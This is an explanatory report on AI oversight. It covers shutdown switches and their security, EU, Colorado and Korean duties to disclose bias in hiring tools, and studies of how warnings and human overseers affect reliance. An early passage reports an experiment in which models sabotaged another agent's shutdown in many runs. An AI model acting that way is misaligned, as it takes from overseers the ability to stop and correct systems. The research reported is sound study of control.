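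A shutdown may also fail to reach every copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This is a serious problem for models that people can download, but less so for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access for everyone.

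Officials might misuse the power, for example by threatening a company with a shutdown to win concessions on something else. To prevent this, Perez proposes that each order state its reasons, name the activity to be stopped, set conditions for resuming it, and expire after a short time unless officials show again that it is necessary. Court review helps, but under the Californian plan the order takes effect first, so a company that wins its case after a week has still lost a week's business, as have its customers.

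A switch that can turn off a widely used model is an attractive target for attackers. An attacker who impersonates an official could use it to cause the disruption that the law was meant to prevent. Systems therefore have to check who issued a stop command and whether that person has the authority to give it. Perez argues that these checks must be independent of the AI being stopped.

AI agents may also interfere with a shutdown. Financial Express describes an experiment in which Amelie Knecht and three colleagues tested whether 17 models would sabotage the shutdown of another agent. The models did so in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. Sabotage was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse, and an explicit instruction not to interfere reduced but did not eliminate it. These controlled tests don't show that an agent could defeat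 a well-protected switch.

Some researchers propose building the shutdown control into the processors, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. Withholding renewal would stop a system without sending it a command it might resist. But an attacker who blocked the renewals could shut down systems that were working properly.

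## What must users be told about biases and limitations?

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants to describe the tool's weaknesses to the organisation that uses it, because a recruiter who doesn't know where the tool goes wrong has little reason to stop, pause or overrule it.

### Limitations, biases and untested conditions

A limitation is a condition in which the system performs badly, such as when the ranking tool receives scanned CVs it can't read. A bias is a systematic difference in error or treatment between groups of people, as when the tool rejects suitable applicants more often if they have taken parental leave. A limitation can cause a bias. If older applicants send scanned CVs more often than younger ones, the tool will treat older applicants worse even if it doesn't use their age.

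The provider also has to distinguish what it found from what it never tested for. "No known bias against older applicants" could mean either that the provider compared 500 older applicants with 500 younger ones and found similar error rates, or that it never recorded anyone's age. In the second case the recruiter should read older applicants' CVs with more care, but she can't tell from the statement which case applies.

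### What the instructions for use must contain

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Paragraph 3 lists their minimum content. The right-hand column shows what the ranking tool's provider might write.

| Paragraph 3 | What the provider must state | Possible entry for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Who it is and how to reach it | Company name and a contact for faults |
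| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Ranking applicants for jobs in shops |
| (b)(ii) | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the accuracy metrics, and what may change these levels | Wrongly rejects 8 per cent of suitable applicants, and more when CVs are scans |
| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | May discriminate if used for office jobs, which the provider did not test |
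| (b)(iv), (vii) | Where applicable, the system's means of explaining its output, and help in interpreting it | The score measures similarity to the job description, not the chance of success |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for specific people or groups | Error rates for applicants with and without parental leave |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, specifications for input data, or other relevant facts about the training and test data | Accepts CVs in English; learned from applications to twelve retailers |
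| (c) | Changes that it planned before the first conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act | A new list of job titles every quarter |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | How to stop the tool, restore a candidate and sample low-ranked CVs |
| (e) | Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | Runs in a browser; monthly updates |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Where to find the record of every score and email |

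Only item (b)(v) would reveal a bias, and the words "when appropriate" weaken it. The Act doesn't define when results for specific groups are appropriate. A hiring tool's provider would struggle to argue that they aren't, since discrimination is the tool's main risk.

The Act also does not specify how to measure a difference between groups, a gap that *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the tool shortlists. Equal opportunity compares the share of *suitable* people in each group whom it shortlists. The tool could satisfy demographic parity by shortlisting 20 per cent of both groups, yet reject a much larger share of the suitable people in one group than in the other. Because a provider can choose the metric that makes its tool look fairest, the instructions should define whichever metric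 they use.

Testing for some biases requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities, which EU data protection law restricts. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the article extends this permission to other AI systems and models but creates no duty to test them. For high-risk systems that learn from data, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data sets for possible biases.

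### An average that hides a group

Suppose the provider tests the ranking tool on 1,000 past applicants whom experienced recruiters judged suitable. Of these, 900 had never taken parental leave and 100 had. The tool wrongly rejects 54 of the 900, or 6 per cent, and 26 of the 100, or 26 per cent. The overall rate is:

(54 + 26) / 1,000 = 8%

A provider that publishes only the 8 per cent figure is telling the truth, but the chain can't tell from that figure that the tool wrongly rejects people who took leave more than four times as often as the others. Errors in the smaller group have little effect on the average. If the tool wrongly rejected 52 of the 100 people in that group instead of 26, the overall rate would rise only to 10.6 per cent.

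The 8 per cent figure is also misleading for any employer whose applicants differ from those in the test. If half of the retail chain's suitable applicants had taken parental leave, the tool would wrongly reject 16 per cent of all suitable applicants.

Small groups give less certain results, so the disclosure needs a margin of error. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* people, the usual approximation at 95 per cent confidence is:

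margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives 1.6 percentage points for the larger group and 8.6 for the smaller one. A useful entry in the instructions would look like this:

| Suitable applicants in the test | Tested | Wrongly rejected | Rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parental leave | 900 | 54 | 6% | 4–8% |
| Parental leave | 100 | 26 | 26% | 17–35% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 6–10% |

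> The tool rejects suitable applicants who have taken parental leave about four times as often as other suitable applicants. The provider has not found the cause. Users should not send automatic rejections to this group and should read their CVs whatever the score. The test included eight applicants over 60, too few for a comparison, and no CVs in languages other than English. Recruiters decided who counted as suitable, and their judgements may also be biased.

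The two ranges are far apart, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the margin accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for differences between the test group and the chain's real applicants, or for recruiters' mistakes about who was suitable. That is why the note mentions both the gaps in the test and the recruiters.

### What reaches the recruiter and the applicant

Teodorescu and colleagues quote a version of Article 13 that required the system to be transparent to "users". The adopted text uses "deployers" instead, so the information goes to the retail chain as an organisation. Article 13 does not require anyone to pass the table on to the recruiter, so the table could easily stay with the department that bought the tool.

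Other provisions partly fill this gap. Article 14 requires the tool to enable her to understand its limitations, and Article 26 requires the chain to ensure she is competent and trained. The provider can most simply meet its duty by putting the parental-leave warning on the ranking screen, beside the names it concerns. Article 26(9), in the European Commission's edition, also requires the chain to use the Article 13 information when it assesses the tool's impact on data protection.

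Applicants are entitled to much less information than the chain. Article 26(11) requires the chain to tell them that it is using a high-risk AI system on them, but not how often the system is wrong. If the chain used the tool on its own staff, such as to decide promotions, Article 26(7) would also require it to tell them and their representatives beforehand.

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a rejected applicant ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, affects her legally or to a similar degree, and, in her view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Steptoe notes an exception for safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies.

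BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* likewise says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Yet the chain could answer an applicant fully under Article 86 without mentioning the 26 per cent. It would explain her score and what the recruiter did with it, but the evidence of bias is in how the tool treats other applicants. An applicant with strong grounds for a discrimination claim might therefore never see the table.

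According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right to an explanation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide that right. It could still matter for the ranking tool, because the GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers decisions a recruiter makes based on a score.

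It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus postponed Article 26 to December 2027 for systems like the ranking tool, but it did not postpone Article 86, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so an employer could argue to a rejected applicant that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until December 2027. Until a court settles the point, an applicant whom the tool rejected without any human decision has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

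### Instructions, cards and one-line notices

Instructions for use describe a finished product to customers, while model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe the underlying model to anyone who may want to build on it. A card covers the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, the test data and the results. The results are broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as older women, so they should show differences in performance that an average would hide.

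Many model cards don't describe the model's limitations. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, where a card serves as the model's front page. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the most neglected.

The large AI companies publish longer documents, called system cards, with their major models. These focus on dangerous capabilities and the model's safeguards, and some include bias tests. The tests usually ask the model general questions, so the retail chain can't learn from them how a hiring tool built on the model treats parents.

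Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* why the finished tool needs its own test. They describe a process in which software extracts the text of a CV, turns it into numbers, scores its similarity to the job description and draws up a shortlist. If the extraction step loses half a page, the applicant gets a low score even if the underlying model is fair, and no system card would show the error.

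Consumer chatbots usually carry a one-line warning, such as "AI can make mistakes". Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. But Article 50 doesn't require providers to state what their chatbots do badly. A general warning is true of every chatbot, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. It is more informative to name a particular weakness, for example by noting under an answer about train times that the chatbot has no live timetable.

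Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public dashboard where anyone could filter a system's results by characteristics such as sex or age and see whether an outside auditor had checked them. An applicant could then find the 26 per cent for herself. The researchers worry about the amount of computing this would take, because they calculate that seven characteristics would require 5,040 scores. But 5,040 is the number of orders in which seven characteristics can be listed. There are only 127 combinations of them, although the number of groups can still be large because each characteristic has several values. Many of those groups would contain too few people to give a reliable rate, which is a harder problem than the computing.

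### Duties in Korea and Colorado

Korea's framework act on AI counts hiring among its high-impact uses. Article 34 requires operators to draw up and carry out a plan for explaining, as far as technically feasible, the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of its training data. The article doesn't mention error rates or differences between groups, so an operator could explain every ranking without disclosing such differences. A separate article requires operators to notify users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI.

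Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before that law took effect. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, developers must give deployers a statement of intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, and the system's known limitations and risks. They must also supply instructions for monitoring and human review, and notify deployers of important updates.

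The act's weak point is that developers must disclose only "known" risks and have no duty to test for them. A developer that ran the 1,000-applicant test would have to disclose the result, while a competitor that never ran one would have nothing to disclose. The law that the act replaced was stricter because it required developers to report known discrimination risks to deployers and the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovery, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

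Colorado's act is more explicit than the EU's about what information the person reviewing a decision must have. A rejected applicant can ask for human review, which the employer must provide if it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's material limitations and the main factors behind it, and must not simply default to the system's output. The weakness is that this review happens only after a rejection, and only if the applicant asks for it.

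Colorado applicants also learn more about their own cases. The employer must tell them about the tool beforehand and explain its role within 30 days of a rejection. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) barred employers from giving "internal standards" as a reason and required them to reveal any score they relied on. The revised October draft also required the notice to identify any factor that led to automatic disqualification, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*.

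The department adopted final rules on 19 November. They require an employer that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable to support its refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. Enforcement may start later than the act's effective date because Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the act. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, as Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains. xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to file that motion.

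### American medical devices and health records

The Colorado act exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. Most of the act also doesn't apply to hospitals covered by federal health-privacy law, except when they hire staff. These hospitals must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, so a doctor who wants more detail has to look to federal rules.

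Federal law requires a medical device's labelling to give directions for its use. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that the labelling of AI devices also describe the training and test data, known limitations and performance across patient groups. It suggested a model card as one way to present this information.

A 2024 US health department rule went further for health-record software. It required developers of certified software to let hospitals look up 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, the uses to avoid and the results of fairness tests. For some items, such as tests on outside data, the software had to show when the information was missing, so hospitals could tell an untested tool from one that had passed. Neither Colorado's act nor Korea's Article 34 expressly requires this distinction. In December 2025 the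 department proposed dropping these requirements to reduce the burden on developers. A hospital that depends on the information would be wise to require it in the purchase contract.

### Objections from providers

Article 13 covers only "known or foreseeable" circumstances, so it doesn't require providers to anticipate every use of their product. The ranking tool's provider should anticipate that an employer will try it on office jobs, but perhaps not that someone will use it to pair up mentors.

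The objection is more serious for tools built on another company's model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, point out that the provider may lack information about that model, as with agents, but remains responsible for compliance. The provider can't describe training data it has never seen, but it can test the finished tool on 1,000 CVs without access to the model's inner workings, and it can state which facts the developer withheld. It would have to repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

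Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information, at least about error rates. The table of wrongful rejections reveals neither the code nor the scoring method. Colorado lets developers withhold trade secrets but requires them to tell the deployer that they have done so. The August draft would also have made them cite the legal basis and supply a version without the secret. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company citing trade secrets in response to a request for an explanation must submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the person may see. Developers have a better reason to keep the scoring criteria secret, because applicants who know which phrases raise a score will put them in their CVs.

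Disclosure can also create evidence for a lawsuit. Once the provider has written down the 26 per cent, neither it nor the chain can claim ignorance. Under the liability section of Colorado's act, developers don't answer for discrimination that results from uses they neither intended nor documented, marketed or contracted for, so a precise statement of intended uses helps protect them. For intended uses, courts divide the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can shift its own share to the other by contract. If a law covers only known risks, a cautious lawyer might advise the developer not to test at all. The best remedy is to require the test, so that a provider can't reduce its liability by staying ignorant.

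Businesses also complain about cost. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that Colorado published no estimate of what compliance would cost, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The complaint is fair when rules are adopted six weeks before they take effect, but it is a less convincing argument against disclosing test results that a developer already has.

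The most important objection is that disclosing a bias does not remove it. A warning in the instructions does not help applicants whom a biased hiring tool rejects, and a provider might treat the warning as permission to sell a discriminatory tool. Legally, it is not. Colorado's act states that compliance with it is no defence to a breach of other laws, including those against discrimination, and the EU's Act requires providers to reduce risks before they leave the remainder to overseers.

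Disclosure still helps the chain decide where to put its effort while the fault exists. If recruiters read the rejected CVs of everyone who took parental leave and reinstate 20 of the 26 suitable applicants among them, the group's error rate falls to 6 per cent, the same as for everyone else. The chain pays for that reading in every hiring round, so it has good reason to press the provider for a repair or buy a different tool.

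## Do warnings and disclosures change how people rely on AI?

A warning is useful if it helps people make better decisions. Making them more cautious is not enough, because a recruiter who ignores the ranking tool when it is right also harms applicants. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means avoiding both overreliance (following a system when it is wrong) and underreliance (not following it when it is right).

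Suppose the tool recommends inviting or rejecting each of 100 applicants, and 90 of the recommendations are right. The table shows what a recruiter might do before and after the provider adds a warning.

| | Recruiter follows the tool | Recruiter departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (90 cases) | 85 before, 72 after | 5 before, 18 after (underreliance) |
| Tool is wrong (10 cases) | 8 before, 5 after (overreliance) | 2 before, 5 after |

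The recruiter made 87 right decisions before the warning and only 77 after it, because she now trusts the tool less both when it is right and when it is wrong. A provider that measured only overreliance would still call this warning a success.

### General notices and accuracy figures

A general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" repeats what most users already know. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. Eighty-one per cent had noticed a chatbot giving them inaccurate information in the previous 30 days, and about 95 per cent said they checked answers at least some of the time. The notice may still help newcomers, but testing this would require an experiment in which only some users see it.

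An accuracy figure is more informative, but it is the same for every output. Suppose the recruiter knows that the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, that she would be right 80 per cent of the time on her own, and that she can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Her best policy is to accept them all, so a correct figure can encourage the routine acceptance that oversight is supposed to prevent.

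An accuracy figure is more useful for deciding whether to use a system at all. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Some also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right only half the time. People who saw these answers got 64 per cent of the questions right, compared with 74 per cent for people who had no AI. Anyone who knew that the system was right only half the time would have done better to ignore its answers.

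### Uncertainty expressed in words

Two other groups in the same experiment saw answers that expressed uncertainty half the time, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). The first-person group got 73 per cent of the questions right, clearly more than the 64 per cent for people who saw no hedges. The impersonal group got 68 per cent, but its lead over the no-hedge group could be due to chance.

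Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group:

| Wording | Right answers that people followed | Wrong answers that people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% without a hedge, 89% with one | 44% without a hedge, 52% with one |
| Impersonal | 95% without a hedge, 83% with one | 33% without a hedge, 48% with one |

Both hedges reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. Even with the first-person hedge, people accepted almost half of the wrong answers. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

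Whether such a hedge improves decisions overall depends on how often the system is right. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are right, *L* the fall in the share of right outputs that people follow, and *G* the rise in the share of wrong outputs that they reject. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of right decisions changes by:

change = (1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*

For the first-person hedge, *G* is 8.4 percentage points and *L* is 3.0, so the change is positive only if the system is right less than about 74 per cent of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57 per cent. If the ranking tool is right 90 per cent of the time and hedges every recommendation, the recruiter would make about two fewer right decisions in every 100 with the first-person wording. These limits are rough because they rest on an exploratory analysis, and people may react differently to a system that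 is usually right.

First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, which gives providers a commercial reason to avoid such hedges. Kim and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, advise regulators against requiring this wording in all cases until there is more research. Their results support that advice, because a small change in wording altered the effect.

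### A confidence signal for each output

A hedge does less damage if it appears mainly on wrong outputs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes this property, discrimination, from calibration. A confidence signal discriminates if it separates right outputs from wrong ones, and it is calibrated if it matches the system's average accuracy. Suppose the ranking tool labels all 400 recommendations "90 per cent confident" and 360 are right. The label is perfectly calibrated but does not help the recruiter find the 40 errors.

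*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models convey their confidence to users. The 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The study measured discrimination as the probability that a random right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

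The researchers then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". To simulate a system that hedges appropriately, they kept only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. However, their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

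People who changed the model's answer probably lacked the knowledge to find a better one. They were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may explain why hedges improved their accuracy. Likewise, a recruiter who is warned to doubt a score needs the CV and the selection criteria at hand to check it.

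Providers also can't depend on the model to express uncertainty. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which leads people to rely on wrong outputs.

Confidence labels can mislead when they are wrong. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. They independently varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with a signal of high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, so a signal unrelated to correctness influenced people about as much as correctness did.

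The indicators' effect on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, but this matters little for oversight because a warning has to work before they find out. The experiment's more serious limitation is that it measured opinions, which may not match behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' study, people said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72 per cent of questions, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35 per cent.

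Confidence percentages also need a definition. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought the percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### Do people correct for a bias they know about?

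Someone who learns that a system is biased may still not know how to correct for it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested this with models that were biased either directly or through a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected one. In hiring, a gap in a CV could be a proxy for parental leave. Disclosing the bias helped people recognise the proxy kind, and their decisions became fairer. But people who received both the disclosure and explanations of the outputs were no better at correcting bias than people who received neither, though they were better at recognising it.

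Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to decide whether to grant parole under three conditions: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The order of the conditions varied from person to person. On average, the gap between a person's accuracy on black candidates and on white candidates was smallest with the chart.

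This result is less convincing than it looks, because people made more decisions in some conditions than in others. Someone who decides only eight cases can easily be more accurate on one group than another by luck. The last column shows the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap in the study | Gap expected by chance |
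|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Chance alone could therefore produce the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the number of decisions would not distort the comparison, but judging by these figures, it seems to have done so. They also simulated the bias in the charts and balanced the AI's advice between the groups, so participants had no real bias to correct.

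A better experiment would use a system with a real bias, give every participant the same number of decisions, and detect overcorrection. For example, a recruiter who knows that the ranking tool wrongly rejects people who took parental leave could ignore the problem, read those applicants' CVs carefully, or invite all of them. Inviting them all would eliminate the wrongful rejections but also let through every unsuitable applicant in the group, so researchers need to count both kinds of error.

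### How often do chatbots warn people?

The best evidence on how often chatbots include warnings comes from medical questions, where the rate seems to have fallen sharply. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 12.4 per cent for 2023 models, 7.5 per cent for 2024 models and 0.97 per cent for 2025 models.

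The 2022 baseline is weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also used the developer interface to query the models, so they would have missed any standing notice in a chatbot's app. For medical images, they report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 to 1.05 per cent. The 1.05 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with their result for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to 26 to 69 per cent of its answers, depending on the type of image.

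*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) also found few explicit disclaimers in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Only 11 per cent included a statement that the model was not qualified, but 85 per cent advised seeing a professional. The models gave that advice in 95 per cent of answers to patients and caregivers and 66 per cent of answers to clinicians. The 11 per cent rate of explicit disclaimers is far below the 81 per cent that Sharma and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the two studies used different mental-health questions.

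How often chatbots give warnings depends on what counts as a warning and on the type of question. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted any advice to seek care as a warning and found a disclaimer or referral in 99 per cent of answers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, 83 per cent of answers to text questions had a disclaimer, but only 28 per cent of answers about images did. But in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included one in 97 per cent of its answers about hip X-rays. The decline that Sharma and colleagues found is therefore real for their strict definition and their questions, but it doesn't mean that chatbots have stopped referring people to doctors.

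A disclaimer also does little to protect users if it is missing from the answers that could harm them. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested both models on ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with the share that were potentially harmful.

### Why people stop noticing a constant warning

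Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. If a notice appears above all 400 of the ranking tool's recommendations and 360 are right, the recruiter learns that she can nearly always ignore it. Hospital staff have the same problem with monitors that sound too many false alarms.

Now suppose the tool warns only about doubtful recommendations, flagging 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. Of its 60 warnings, 24 (40 per cent) are justified, compared with 10 per cent for the constant notice, so the recruiter has more reason to keep reading them. If people respond to each warning as they did to Kim and colleagues' first-person hedge, the formula gives a gain of 0.2 right decisions per 100 instead of a loss of almost two.

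The experiments do not show how long people's attention would last. Participants answered eight questions in Kim and colleagues' study and 40 in Steyvers and colleagues', which is much less exposure than a recruiter gets in a week. People may also start to ignore specific warnings if too many are false.

Specific warnings have drawbacks too. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. People may also take the absence of a warning as reassurance. A participant in Kim and colleagues' study wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." In the example above, 16 of the 40 wrong recommendations would carry no warning.

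Timing and placement determine whether the recruiter can act on a warning. A notice at login comes long before she reaches the applicant it concerns, and one after the rejection email has gone out comes too late. Kim and colleagues put the hedge at the start of the answer, so people read it before the conclusion, while most of Warren and colleagues' confidence signals appeared below the answer. The difference in placement might partly explain the stronger results for hedges, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

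### Document, standing notice or warning at the moment of decision?

A provider that must disclose the ranking tool's faults needs a document to inform decisions the retail chain makes in advance, such as whether to buy the tool and which jobs to use it for. The provider can also use the document to specify which rejected CVs recruiters should read in every round. But the document is a poor way to influence a recruiter halfway through a list, who may never have seen it.

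A standing notice suits facts that apply to every output, such as what a score measures or that the provider tested the tool only on shop jobs. It should be short and specific, and the provider should not rely on it to help users catch individual errors.

For those, the best option is a warning shown beside the applicant's name before the recruiter decides. The provider doesn't always need a model's confidence score to trigger it. The tool can detect conditions in which it is known to fail, such as a scanned CV or half a page of missing text. A warning such as "Page 2 could not be read. Open the original CV" gives the recruiter a reason for doubt and something to do about it.

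The provider also has to match the number of warnings to the time the recruiter has to check them. At three minutes per CV, checking 60 flagged CVs takes three hours. If the recruiter has only one hour, the tool should put the 20 most doubtful CVs first, and the chain should hold the other 40 until someone can read them.

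## How well do human overseers catch errors?

A warning beside an applicant's name is useful only if the recruiter can work out whether the tool is wrong. Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which describes how well a person separates a signal, such as a tumour on an X-ray, from harmless things that resemble it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight, where the signal is a wrong or unfair output that the overseer has to pick out from the sound ones.

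### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose the ranking tool makes 1,000 recommendations to invite or reject an applicant, and 5 per cent of them are wrong. The recruiter's hit rate, H, is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct ones that she overrides. The table shows the result if H is 60 per cent and F is 10 per cent.

| | Wrong outputs (50) | Right outputs (950) |
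|---|---|---|
| She overrides | 30 | 95 |
| She leaves alone | 20 | 855 |

The overseer catches 30 of the 50 errors but reverses 95 correct recommendations. The total therefore rises to 115 errors, the 20 she missed plus the 95 she introduced.

Her sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For this recruiter, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.53. Someone who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the model behind the formula, in which signals and noise have bell curves of equal width and d′ is the distance between their centres.

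A recruiter's sensitivity is separate from her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she overrides the AI. If two recruiters have the same sensitivity (d′), the more suspicious one raises more false alarms but misses fewer errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that a screen's design can shift people's criterion without changing their accuracy or their agreement with the AI, which are what researchers usually measure.

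### When does an overseer reduce errors?

If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the overseer lowers the total number of errors only when:

p · H > (1 − p) · F

In the example, the left side is 3 per cent and the right side is 9.5 per cent. With a hit rate of 60 per cent, the recruiter would need a false-alarm rate of about 3.2 per cent to break even. With her actual rates, she would improve the results of a worse tool that was wrong more than one time in seven. As the provider improves the tool, it becomes harder for her to improve its results.

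She could try overriding less often. If only the total number of errors matters, she should override when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one. Under the bell-curve model, these are the best results she could achieve:

| d′ | Errors caught | Right outputs reversed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
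| 1.53 | 6 | 3 | 47 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 6 | 21 |

A stricter criterion keeps the overseer from making things worse, but at her current sensitivity she removes only three errors in 50. To do much better, she needs more skill, more time or better information.

These figures assume that every override flips a yes-or-no answer. If overriding only sends the CV to a colleague, a false alarm takes some reading time but doesn't harm any applicant. If the output is a score from 0 to 100, the recruiter might replace one wrong score with another. The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting a wrong output does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as reversing a right one, the recruiter who leaves 115 errors is still worth having.

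### Doctors reading scans

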